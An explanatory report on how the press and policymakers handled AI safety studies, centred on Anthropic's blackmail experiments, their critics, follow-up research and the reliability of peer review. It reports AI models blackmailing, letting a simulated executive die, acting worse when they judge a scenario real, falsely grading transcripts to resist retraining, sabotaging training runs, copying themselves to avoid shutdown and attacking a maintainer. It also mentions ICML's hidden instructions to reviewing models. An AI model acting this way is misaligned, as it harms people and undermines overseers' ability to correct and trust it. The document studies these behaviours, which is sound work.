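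The June study brought a second wave of news coverage. Three days after its release, Nolan (2025) covered it for Fortune in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*. Nolan quoted the caveat about forced choices in full, but left out that Anthropic knew of no real cases and quoted nobody from outside the company. The article also says that DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest rate, at 79%, but seven models scored lower. The mistake probably came from a chart near the top of Anthropic's report that shows only five models, with DeepSeek-R1 last.

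Lawyers and policy specialists read about the finding in Salib (2025), *AI Might Let You Die to Save Itself*, first published by Lawfare. The title refers to a further experiment, in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave the executive to die. Anthropic called that scenario "extremely contrived". It reported results for only ten models because it had excluded any that often cancelled the alert even when the scenario gave them no reason to let the executive die. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison did reproduce Anthropic's note about the exclusions, and he named the three models that scored below 50%.

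The sceptical coverage had errors too. Edwards (2025) argued in an Ars Technica article, *Is AI really trying to escape human control and blackmail people?*, that sensational framing had made design flaws look like cunning. Edwards wrote that the researchers had told the model its own ethical approaches had already failed, but Anthropic describes emails that only implied human colleagues had tried and failed.

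The next table compares Anthropic's two documents with the articles by Nolan and Edwards and a later one from The Next Web, *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026).

| Detail | System card | June study | Nolan | Edwards | The Next Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The scenario left only two options | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Roughly |
| Models preferred ethical means when they had them | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
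| Nobody knew of a case in real use | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
| Without a threat or a conflicting goal, no model blackmailed | No | Yes | No | No | No |

Of the study's caveats, the articles best preserved the one that the experiments were contrived, perhaps because Anthropic had put it in quotable sentences. All three articles left out the control condition, the most informative result in the study. In that condition, the same models read the same emails about an affair but did not blackmail the executive when they had no motive to.

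The coverage included little outside comment. Nolan and The Next Web quoted no outside sources, and Edwards quoted two people, both from other outlets. Joseph Howley, a classicist at Columbia University, said that the models were "responding exactly as prompted" and that Anthropic was getting the breathless coverage it wanted. Jeffrey Ladish, who directs Palisade Research, a group that runs similar tests and worries about catastrophic risk, said the findings didn't necessarily mean immediate danger. Another story in Fortune (2025) quoted an academic, Simon Goldstein, on developers' race to release the newest model.

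Howley's remark is too strong. No prompt asked for blackmail, and the same prompt produced it in 96% of runs with one model and 9% with another, so the result depended partly on the model. The code was public and the companies sold access to the models, so reporters could have found an outside researcher to rerun the test in an afternoon or so. None of the three articles mentions anyone rerunning it.

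### What 96% measures

A model's output varies from run to run because the software chooses words partly at random. Another 100 runs of the same prompt would give a slightly different count, and a confidence interval shows how much the count might move. The simplest formula is p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the observed rate and n the number of runs. For 96 out of 100 it gives 92% to 100%, but it works badly near 0% and 100%. Wilson's formula is safer there:

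(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

With p = 0.96 and n = 100, the centre is 94.3% and the margin is 4.1 points, so the interval runs from about 90% to 98%. That is quite precise, but the formula covers only chance variation between runs, not any mistakes Claude Sonnet 3.7 may have made in sorting the transcripts.

The confidence interval applies to only one prompt, and adding a few lines to that prompt changed the blackmail rate by much more than the interval allows for. In a further experiment, Anthropic added a short notice telling Claude Opus 4 to decide first whether it was in a test or a real deployment. Out of 500 runs, the model stated that the situation was real in 107 and blackmailed in 55% of those. It stated that it was in a test in 324 and blackmailed in 6.5% of those. It took no position in the other 69. Even if it had blackmailed in all 69, the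 overall rate would have been 30%, compared with 86% or 96% without the notice.

The blackmail rate in actual use also depends on how often AI agents face situations like the one in the experiment. Suppose that w is the share of all jobs given to AI agents that corner the model as the Summit Bridge experiment did, and p is the blackmail rate in those jobs. These jobs then add w × p to the rate in actual use. The experiment estimates p, but nobody has measured w. If one job in a million were like this, such jobs would produce about one case of blackmail per million jobs overall, and if one in a billion were, about one per billion. Using GPT-4.1's 80% for p instead of Claude's 96% lowers the result by a sixth, while the uncertainty about w can change it a thousandfold.

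Calculating the full rate of blackmail would require multiplying how often each situation arises by how often models blackmail in it, then adding the results for every situation agents meet, including those no researcher has thought of. The test therefore sets no upper limit on that rate. Models may also behave worse outside tests than in them. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it stated that the situation was real, although Anthropic warned that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what caused its behaviour.

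Comparisons between models are also less reliable than the intervals suggest. The researchers had repeatedly rewritten the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave, then gave the same prompts to other companies' models. A model with a low score may misbehave more often with a different prompt.

Records of real incidents come closer to showing how often AI agents misbehave in use, but they usually don't include the total number of tasks. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions, excluding tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. Of these, 18 come from METR's own capability tests and 24 from public documents, and METR believes that most of the public ones happened in real use. Nobody knows how many jobs the agents did without incident. The list also partly reflects which company publishes its problems, since 21 of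 the 24 public cases come from Anthropic's system cards.

### Lessons from the apes

The most thorough criticism of this kind of research came from researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute, which does safety testing itself. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals people didn't intend, with attempts to teach apes language in the 1960s and 1970s.

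In those years a chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Researchers and the press were enchanted. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it, and funding soon disappeared.

Summerfield and colleagues think scheming research repeats four of the old mistakes. It relies on anecdotes. In one much-repeated story, GPT-4 hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit and lied about being blind, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. Many studies also lack proper controls. If a model is told to give wrong answers and does, the experiment can't rule out that it was simply following instructions. The field has no agreed theory of what would count as scheming. Researchers also describe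 models as "willing", "pretending" or "understanding" when simpler accounts would fit.

To test whether a menacing story is what makes a model's behavior seem threatening, they suggest a harmless story with the same structure. A model told to recommend one dessert, and then told that another is better, may waver between the two, but nobody would call that a threat to humanity.

The complaint about anecdotes mostly doesn't apply to the blackmail study, since Anthropic reported rates for 16 models, though it illustrated them with the most lurid transcripts. The study also had a control. Summerfield and colleagues acknowledge that not every criticism fits every paper. They object specifically that the scenario blocked other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under heavy pressure, so the result is weak evidence of how often models would resort to blackmail elsewhere. They are right, and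 Anthropic largely says so too. A better control would have kept the threat and the affair but let an honest appeal succeed. Anthropic reports that models prefer ethical means, but neither of its main write-ups gives a rate for such a version.

The suspicion that models were only following instructions fits the results for GPT-4.1, which stopped blackmailing when it had no assigned goal. But Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed in 86% of runs without an assigned goal.

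The criticism of the language used to describe the results is stronger. Anthropic wrote that models "calculated" harm as the best path and acted "intentionally". The transcripts do contain such reasoning, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model can play many roles, as an actor can, and that playing a villain tells us little about what the actor is like. Retellings make the problem worse. In July 2025 Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, told a London audience about a chatbot in another experiment that had copied itself to a new server and "really doesn't want to be shut down". Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) compares his account with Apollo Research's transcripts and concludes that a human had told the chatbot to care.

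However, human-like wording may do less harm to readers than its critics fear. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 815 Americans before and after giving them texts to read. Human-like language in neutral explainers made little or no difference to most of the views they measured. The 97 people who read a separate packet of warnings, which included Anthropic's blackmail text, came away with a worse view of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The experiment covered only one sitting and didn't compare two wordings of the blackmail story. Still, an editor who wants to avoid misleading people should probably worry less about the verb "blackmail" and more about whether the article explains the scenario.

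Anthropic defends contrived tests by arguing that they find failures early, whereas a developer that waits for a realistic case may first see the failure when a customer runs into it. Edwards criticises the coverage but agrees that pushing models to their limits in a controlled setting is valuable. Summerfield and colleagues accept that anecdotes can reveal worst cases and that speed sometimes matters in a field that changes every few months. But they argue that one bad act may be a fluke. When a tennis player wrongly calls a ball out, for example, only repetition can distinguish a mistake from a habit of cheating. They also reject the argument that high stakes justify a lower standard of evidence, because exaggerated claims would make the whole field lose its credibility.

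The defence justifies the claim that models can blackmail. One run would nearly be enough to show that, and the study had hundreds. The defence doesn't justify claims about what models want, or a headline that gives the 96% figure without describing the scenario.

*Lessons from a Chimp* was released as a preprint, like much of the work it criticises. It objects that, as far as its authors could tell, none of the main studies it cites as evidence of scheming had yet passed peer review.

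### Anthropic's explanation and the follow-up

On 8 May 2026 Anthropic explained what it thought had caused the blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that a gap in safety training was largely responsible. Almost all of that training had consisted of ordinary chat, with no practice at using tools such as email. When put in charge of an inbox, the model seems to have fallen back on its first, general training on huge amounts of text, treating the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and continuing it as such stories usually go.

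In a test related to the blackmail experiments, Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further training on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Training on refusals in scenarios close to the test lowered misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also gave the ethical reasons for refusing, the rate fell to about 3%.

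Anthropic had emphasised "deliberate strategic reasoning" in its 2025 report. Its newer explanation is closer to that of critics such as Edwards, who had argued nine months earlier that the models were completing a familiar plot from science fiction and thrillers. The behaviour could still do harm under this explanation, because an agent with access to real email could send a real threat while continuing a story.

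News coverage mostly left out the gap in training. The Next Web blamed stories about evil AI in its headline and quoted Anthropic researchers saying much the same, so the simplification began at the company. Further down, the article called this explanation "one of several true things at once" and said that 96% was not a real-world rate. It again quoted no outside expert.

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, the shorter public version, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test. The Jerusalem Post reported this result, along with the company's warning that it was not a complete solution.

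Perfect scores on the blackmail test need careful interpretation. Kutasov and colleagues disclose that two models, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, had trained on scenarios resembling the test, and that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models. Those later models had no such training, so their perfect scores are stronger evidence of good behaviour. But their training data may have included discussion of the test, which had been widely covered online, and a model that recognises a test may behave well for that reason. When Anthropic researchers suppressed Sonnet 4.5's internal signs of recognising a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%.

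That last figure appears in the follow-up study, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026). Vaughan (2026), in an article for programmers with the same title, says the study came out on 13 July. One of the study's five authors works at the AI Security Institute, where *Lessons from a Chimp* was written. The study describes four new failures, all in simulations: agents secretly changed code, helped a user hide fraud, mislabelled other models' behaviour, and coached an employee to leak confidential information.

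Lynch and colleagues were more careful with numbers than the 2025 report. They ran each agent scenario 20 times per model, printed Wilson intervals on their charts, and warned that 20 runs are too few to rank models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a training run in 11 of 20 attempts, an interval of roughly 34% to 74%. Even a model that committed no sabotage in 20 runs could have a true rate of up to 16%. They also put all the transcripts online and distinguished models that went along with a harmful request from models that acted against their instructions.

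Their mislabelling experiment has the kind of control Summerfield and colleagues had asked for. Claude models graded the same 18 transcripts, in which another model had refused an order on ethical grounds. The researchers changed only a sentence about how the grades would be used. When told that an accurate grade would train future models out of such refusals, Claude Mythos Preview gave a false grade 86% of the time. When told that an accurate grade would have the opposite effect, it did so 17% of the time. This result is awkward for the whole field because researchers routinely use models to grade transcripts, as Anthropic did in the blackmail study.

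The follow-up by Lynch and colleagues also cites a real incident. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used programming library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, which then published a personal attack to force the maintainer to reconsider. This wasn't blackmail over an affair, and one incident doesn't show how often agents behave this way. But a reporter who retells the Summit Bridge story today can't simply repeat Anthropic's 2025 statement that nothing of the kind had happened outside a test.

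## Does peer review show which AI safety studies to trust?

*Lessons from a Chimp* objected that none of the main studies on AI scheming had yet passed peer review. Reporters and officials often start with the same objection, because checking whether a study has been peer reviewed takes a minute and requires no knowledge of machine learning.

There is good reason to ask whether a study has been peer reviewed. Outside specialists have looked for faults in a reviewed paper and its authors have had to answer them, which seldom happens with company reports and forum posts. Review can also add missing facts, as it did for DeepSeek's R1 paper. If the reviewers do their job, readers who can't judge an experiment themselves can rely on the reviewers' judgement.

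Journalists and policymakers have much less reason to rely on peer reviewers' judgement if a second set of reviewers would have decided differently. Machine learning is one of the few fields where researchers have tested this by experiment.

### When two committees judge the same paper

Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, describe an experiment they ran in 2014, when they were in charge of reviewing at the NeurIPS conference. They split the reviewers at random into two groups, and both groups independently reviewed the same randomly chosen papers, about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions. Each paper's authors answered both sets of reviews. In 2021 the organisers repeated the experiment with five times as many papers, this time without telling the committees. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More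 Arbitrary*, report the results and compare them with the 2014 results.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers that two committees judged | 166 | 882 |
| Both accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580, including 118 that authors withdrew |
| Disagreement expected if committees drew lots | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

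The figures for drawing lots come from the formula 2a(1 − a), which gives the share of papers two committees would disagree on if each accepted a share *a* at random. In 2021 the committees accepted 22.7% of papers on average, so drawing lots would have led them to disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%. The real committees disagreed on about a third fewer.

These numbers also show how much an acceptance is worth. In 2021, a paper that one committee accepted had a 49% chance with the other committee, and a paper that one committee rejected had a 15% chance. So acceptance does carry information, but about half of the accepted papers would have missed out with different reviewers. (Anyone looking this up should be careful with the figure 50.6%. As Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, points out, it was the share of accepted papers that the other committee also accepted in 2014, but the share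 that the other committee rejected in 2021.)

Rejection seldom meant that a paper was wrong. In the 2021 experiment, NeurIPS published any paper that either committee wanted, unless it had a "fatal flaw". Of the papers on which the committees disagreed, NeurIPS rejected only four for that reason. The committees couldn't agree on whether the flaws in two others were fatal, and NeurIPS accepted both with conditions. The remaining disagreements were presumably about novelty, importance or how much evidence is enough. A conference rejection alone therefore doesn't show a reporter that a study is wrong. But each of the four papers with a fatal flaw also had one committee that was ready to publish it.

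The committees were particularly bad at agreeing on which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for talks and other special attention, the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists. So if a press release mentions that a paper was selected for an oral presentation at NeurIPS, that is very little extra evidence of quality beyond the paper's acceptance.

Cortes and Lawrence attribute much of the inconsistency to the reviewers' scores. They split each score into a part shared by all the paper's reviewers, a part for how generous that reviewer was in general, and a remainder for that reviewer's opinion of the paper. After they removed the generosity part, opinion accounted for half of the remaining variation. They also compared scores with citations seven years later and found no detectable relationship among 414 accepted papers. Among the rejected papers they could trace, those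 with lower scores tended to have fewer citations.

Cortes and Lawrence conclude that the 2014 review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. Citations measure influence rather than truth, but the committees' decisions also support this conclusion, since both rejected the same 101 of the 166 papers. Peer review seems to work best for removing the weakest work.

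### Estimates since 2021

Both experiments are now dated. NeurIPS had 9,122 submissions in 2021 and more than twice as many in 2025, and reviewers in 2021 couldn't yet use ChatGPT to write their reviews. Nobody has run a third experiment, so researchers have tried to estimate the same quantity from the scores that ICLR makes public.

Huang fitted a statistical model to ICLR's final scores from 2017 to 2025 and used it to simulate two committees for each paper. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend over the nine years. The true figure may be a little higher, because the method's estimate was too low when Huang checked it against the 2021 experiment. Excluding withdrawn papers, the method predicted 21.9% disagreement with four reviewers per paper, while the real committees had disagreed on 26.6%.

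Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker (2026) are more pessimistic in *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To*. They simulated a conference that accepts the top 32% of papers, using the scores reviewers gave before seeing the authors' replies. In the simulation, new reviewers would have accepted 56% of the accepted papers again in 2023, but only 47% for the 2027 conference, whose reviews came out this autumn. Random selection would accept 32% of them again. They also estimate that a paper in the top tenth had a 13% chance of rejection in 2023 and has a 25% chance now. Because nobody can observe a paper's true quality, "top" means only that many independent reviewers would rate the paper highly.

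In the simulation, the accepted list got worse by 5.4 points between 2026 and 2027, and 4.7 of those points came from two changes at ICLR rather than from worse reviewers. ICLR had 40,458 papers reach review, more than double the year before. Papers in the data had about three reviews each instead of about four, and ICLR replaced a six-level rating scale with a four-level one.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, because they measure different stages of review. Arbuzov and colleagues also find no trend in final scores up to 2025. They argue that discussion brings reviewers closer together without making them more accurate. The 2021 experiment gives this some support, because the correlation between the two committees' average scores was 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after it. But it isn't possible to tell from the scores how often an author's reply corrected a reviewer's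 mistake. Arbuzov and colleagues are also promoting their own design for conference review, which gives them a reason to find fault with the current one.

These numbers describe machine learning papers in general. Safety papers may do better or worse, and their reviewers may themselves have industry ties.

### Reviews written by AI

Reviewers for ICLR 2026 could use a language model to fix their grammar, but those who had one write the whole review risked breaching the conference's code of ethics. Many seem to have done so anyway. In *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated*, Emi (2025) ran detection software on all the reviews and classed 15,899 as fully AI-generated and more than half as involving at least some AI.

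Pangram sells the software, so its estimate needs an outside check. Two papers provide one, with conflicting results. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) looked for authors who had publicly accused an ICLR 2026 reviewer of using AI, and found that Pangram had flagged 50 of the 58 reviews in question. That is encouraging, but authors complain about the most blatant cases, which are also the easiest for software to catch. *Sem-Detect* (2026) compared Pangram's detector with a new rival on reviews of about 600 papers. Pangram's labelled 24% of the reviews as AI-generated, while the rival labelled only 5%.

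The two detectors differ mainly in where they draw the line between a review that AI wrote and one that AI polished. With both categories combined, Pangram's detector flags 56% of the sample and its rival flags 66%. Nobody knows the true figures for these reviews, and the headline figure of "about a fifth" is much less certain than it seems.

Even the low estimate matters, because each paper gets several reviews. Suppose each paper has four and AI-written reviews are spread randomly among papers. If 5% of reviews are AI-written, about 19% of papers would have at least one, and if 21% are, about 61% would.

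AI reviews can be good. The AAAI conference tried out official AI reviews for its 2026 meeting and surveyed authors, reviewers and organisers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that, across 5,834 responses, the AI reviews were rated higher than the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional, and the AI misread some equations and tables and struggled to tell serious problems from minor ones. But everybody at AAAI knew which reviews came from a machine, whereas a reader who sees "peer-reviewed" on an ICLR paper assumes that specialists read it. Emi found that ICLR reviews with more AI involvement gave higher scores.

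Conferences have begun to punish reviewers who break rules against using language models. ICML hid text in the papers it sent to reviewers for its 2026 meeting, instructing any language model that wrote a review to include telltale signs. It then rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because their authors had broken the rules when reviewing other people's work, Library Learning Space reported. Because the rejections were for misconduct in reviewing, they aren't evidence that the papers themselves were poor.

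### Why safety researchers skip review

Speed is the most obvious reason safety researchers publish before peer review. NeurIPS took four months to reach decisions in 2021, and the emergent misalignment finding took about eleven months to get from a forum post into Nature. A researcher who finds a dangerous behaviour in a model that millions of people use has good reason to tell them without waiting that long.

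Companies also have little to gain from review. A developer can reach more readers through its own website than through any conference, and its researchers don't need accepted papers to win grants or promotions. Reviewers might ask for training details that the company wants to keep secret.

Some safety research doesn't suit the existing venues. Machine learning conferences tend to reward papers that improve scores on a standard test, and an argument about how a future system might pursue its goals doesn't do that. Qualified reviewers for such an argument may also be hard to find.

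Studies with human participants have a different problem, because technical reviewers at a conference may judge the method as much as the paper. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. When asked how to study particular risks, technical researchers saw less advantage than social scientists did in research with people over methods such as automated tests. One doctoral student who does theoretical work feared that colleagues would not consider someone who ran human studies a proper theorist.

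Many safety researchers have a low opinion of academic publishing. A student told Bo and colleagues that there is "probably some prejudice" in the safety community, where people believe that a lot of the good research hasn't come from traditional academia. Able AI safety researchers often don't try to publish in journals, so a missing review is less suspicious than it would be in medicine, where nearly every serious researcher tries to publish in one.

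### Is a laboratory's name better evidence?

Some people who work in AI conclude that a reputable industry laboratory's name is stronger evidence than peer review. They argue that most papers are weak, including most that pass peer review, and that the laboratories employ many of the best researchers. One could add that a well-known laboratory has a reputation to lose, and that its staff can look inside models that conference reviewers never see.

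One objection is that this favours the companies under scrutiny. A policy manager at a European nonprofit told Bo and colleagues that much of the evidence comes from firms with "business incentives" to make their models look robust. The manager called it "very problematic" that everyone defers to these firms because they have the best scientists. An academic in the same study suggested that companies should behave more like universities if they want their risky research to be rigorous.

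These are individuals' remarks from a study on a different topic, research with human participants. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through one conference, about 71% of the survey sample worked in academia, and only one of the 17 interviewees worked in industry. People outside the companies also have their own reasons to want less deference to those companies. The objection is still right. Although a laboratory's name is a fair reason to believe that it ran an experiment competently, it is a poor reason to believe the laboratory's conclusion that its own product is safe.

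Relying on famous names, including those of universities, also puts a newcomer with a good experiment at a disadvantage, so many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers.

### The Toner-Rodgers preprint

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, posted a preprint called *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described a randomised trial in which 1,018 scientists at a large American company received an AI tool for designing materials. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials, filed 39% more patents and produced 17% more prototypes. The preprint was about productivity, not safety, but it shared a weakness with much safety research, because its evidence came from inside a company and outsiders couldn't see it.

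The Wall Street Journal covered the paper within weeks. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel prize in economics, called it "fantastic", and David Autor, another leading MIT economist, said "I was floored". The Atlantic and Nature also covered it, according to *AI, Materials, and Fraud, Oh My!*, a materials scientist's post on the blog The BS Detector.

In January 2025 a computer scientist who knew the materials field asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked, and why a laboratory he had never heard of had made such gains. They took their concerns to MIT, which began a confidential review in early February. Meanwhile, the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, cited the paper in a report dated 27 March, and the European Central Bank cited it on 1 April, according to Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct*.

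On 16 May MIT stated publicly, in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data", and asked arXiv to mark the paper as withdrawn. MIT had told the author to request this, but the author had not done so. ArXiv later removed the paper, citing doubts about the data and incomplete ethics approval, according to an editor's note The Atlantic added to its podcast episode about the study, *The Scientist vs. the Machine* (2025). MIT says privacy law prevents it from disclosing what its review found. According to The BS Detector, the data were probably invented.

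The paper was already going through peer review at the Quarterly Journal of Economics, one of the most prestigious journals in the field. Toner-Rodgers said on his website that the journal had invited a revised version, which usually means the editors see a good chance of publication. According to The BS Detector, the paper would have passed if it had attracted less attention.

A careful reviewer could have caught some problems from the text alone. One table marked an estimate of 0.195, with a standard error of 0.105, as significant at the 1% level. The estimate is only 1.86 times its standard error, which usually falls short even of the 5% level. But an honest author can make that mistake, and a reviewer who pointed it out would probably have received a corrected table and a more convincing paper.

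Spotting the more telling problems required expertise in materials science. The BS Detector notes that hardly any company employs that many scientists to discover materials in fields as different as metals and biomaterials. The paper also claimed to measure how new each material was by comparing crystal structures, which is hard even for specialists and makes little sense across such different classes of material. An economics journal would normally send a paper on productivity to economists, and the economists who had seen this one were impressed.

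Peer review takes researchers' integrity for granted, so an ordinary reviewer would not have checked whether the experiment took place. Checking would have meant calling the company or looking at the original records, and reviewers don't usually do either. Slashdot's *How An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, which summarises a later Wall Street Journal investigation, attributes the student's success partly to a culture at MIT that takes integrity for granted.

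The study had the backing of a famous university and two eminent economists. The reporters who covered it still got it wrong, though a materials scientist might have warned them within an afternoon.

### Fewer papers, and a new journal

ArXiv's rules against the flood of AI-written papers don't show readers which papers to trust. In 2025, its computer science section began requiring outside review for review articles and position papers, complaining that many were "little more than annotated bibliographies", as 404 Media reported. That rule relies on outside reviewers, who already have too much to read. The limit of two submissions per person a month, added in October 2026, doesn't test whether the papers are any good.

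Conferences are limiting submissions too. ICLR capped submissions at 20 papers per author for 2027, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for conferences on language technology, introduced the same cap in October, with at most five as first author, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026). Arbuzov and colleagues object that such limits change who reviews and how much they review, but leave decisions about which papers to accept as unreliable as before. In their simulation, those decisions were already unreliable in 2023, when ICLR had fewer than 5,000 papers to review.

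More reviewing wouldn't help much. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that returning to 2026's number of reviews per paper would take about 50 working years of experts' time and raise the share of accepted papers that deserved acceptance from 58.5% to 60.8%.

A group of researchers has announced a journal for AI alignment that will pay reviewers and credit them publicly. It aims to publish papers about a month after submission. Each accepted paper will come with a short guide in which its reviewers explain the paper's contribution, intended readers and limits. A reporter would learn far more from this guide than from knowing only that the paper was accepted.

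The journal won't settle many arguments about experiments like the blackmail study, at least at first, because its founders want to start with theory and experiments that bear directly on it. They don't plan to publish replications at launch. The journal also has potential conflicts of interest. Donors fund it, which the founders acknowledge will influence how it develops, and two of its four initial advisers work at Google DeepMind.

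### What other checks can find

A reader who can't rely on peer review can look for other signs that somebody has tested a result. Each kind of test catches a different kind of mistake.

| Check | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody reruns the released code on the released data | Miscalculations, missing steps, results that the code doesn't produce | Invented data, a badly designed test |
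| Another team repeats the study with new data, prompts or models | Flukes, findings that depend on one prompt or model | A flaw that both studies share |
| The researchers publish their plan before they start | Results picked out afterwards because they looked good | A poor plan |
| An outside expert publishes a review | Weak design, conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Anything the expert had no access to |

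Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, warns against reading too much into the first three. Hullman distinguishes checking whether a paper is what it claims to be from judging whether it is good science. Something is wrong if the released code doesn't produce the published numbers, but a paper whose code does produce them has passed only a minimum test. If Toner-Rodgers had released a spreadsheet, anyone could have reproduced the results from it, whether or not the numbers in it were real.

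Replication is stronger evidence than peer review, but it can mislead too. A model may do well on several tests because the answers to all of them leaked into its training data, or because the scoring method rewards superficial behaviour. Repeating the tests would then reproduce the error. A failed replication doesn't always refute a safety study. If researchers showed last year that a model could deceive its users and a newer model doesn't, the company may have fixed the problem.

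Rerunning the blackmail study's released code could confirm the reported rates, and testing new scenarios could show how far those rates depend on a set-up that corners the model. Neither could settle whether the result applies to real companies. That takes argument by people who understand the method, which *Lessons from a Chimp* provided.

Published reviews are probably the most useful of these checks for someone on a deadline, because an expert has already read the paper. ICLR posts its reviews publicly online, including those of many rejected or withdrawn papers. A reporter with a new preprint can search for its title there and may find objections from three or four specialists, along with the authors' replies. System cards have no such page, but a developer that wants outsiders to believe its card could pay for an independent review and publish it in full, with a note on what the reviewer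 was allowed to see.

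## How do policymakers decide which AI research to rely on?

A witness, an adviser or a lobbyist usually chooses which studies legislators see, so in practice legislators judge the person who brought the study. Most of the evidence on this comes from the United States, where research reaches legislators by six main routes.

| Route | Who selects the evidence |
|---|---|
| Public hearing | Committee leaders choose the witnesses, and the witnesses choose what to cite |
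| Closed meeting or company briefing | A politician chooses the guests, and the guests choose what to present |
| Staff briefing | Committee staff, then the legislator's own staff |
| Seconded fellow (an expert on loan, whose salary an outside body pays) | The fellow, on tasks agreed with the host office |
| Think-tank report | The think tank's researchers, then the official who decides which think tanks to read |
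| Government institute | Its own scientists, although developers control access to unreleased models |

### The Senate's AI hearings

In 2023 and 2024 a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee held six hearings titled "Oversight of AI". In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed the 15 hours of testimony by marking passages of about three lines each and grouping them into themes.

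The appendix to Leach's paper lists 21 witnesses, of whom eight worked solely for technology companies. Leach classifies three more as partly from industry and two as formerly from it. The rest were four academics, three people from media businesses and New Hampshire's secretary of state. Industry's share was therefore between 38% and 62%, depending on whether one counts the witnesses partly or formerly from it. Leach nevertheless writes that the participants "overwhelmingly represent the technology industry", and at one point that ten of sixteen came from it. Company executives did make up five of the nine witnesses at the first three hearings, which dealt with AI rules in general. They included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic.

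A witness's ties to industry are a poor guide to what they will say. Leach counts Yoshua Bengio as partly from industry, but Bengio had signed a letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

Leach found that industry witnesses kept raising three ideas and senators kept repeating them: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead so that American values prevail. Senators sometimes left out the witnesses' caveats. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the first hearing that the company hoped one day to help cure cancer, but that "our current systems aren't yet capable of doing these things". At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat.

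Showing that the senators got these ideas from the witnesses is harder. Leach quotes an Nvidia executive who told the third hearing that the AI genie was out of the bottle, and notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same image. But Booker had already used it at the first hearing. Leach also looked specifically for ideas that favour industry, and didn't count how often each one came up or compare companies' testimony with academics'. One of the boldest claims came from an academic, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more without explaining the figure to the senators.

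Leach's better point is that predictions took the place of evidence. That applies to warnings as well as promises. Blumenthal's view that "superhuman AI" might be only a couple of years away was also a forecast.

### Closed meetings

A hearing at least leaves a transcript that experts can check. But in September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, invited technology executives, union leaders and a few researchers to discuss AI regulation in private. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives among the 22 reported guests. That count is rough, because the article describes Bill Gates and Eric Schmidt as chief executives, although both had left those jobs years before, and lists a co-founder of Anthropic among the three researchers and advocates.

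Senators could submit written questions but could not question the guests directly. Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, objected. If an executive misdescribed a study in that room, no outside researcher could correct it later.

Companies also pay for regular access. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter (Lazzaro, 2023), reports that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022. That figure covers lobbying on all subjects, not only AI.

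### Staff, and the dispute over Horizon fellows

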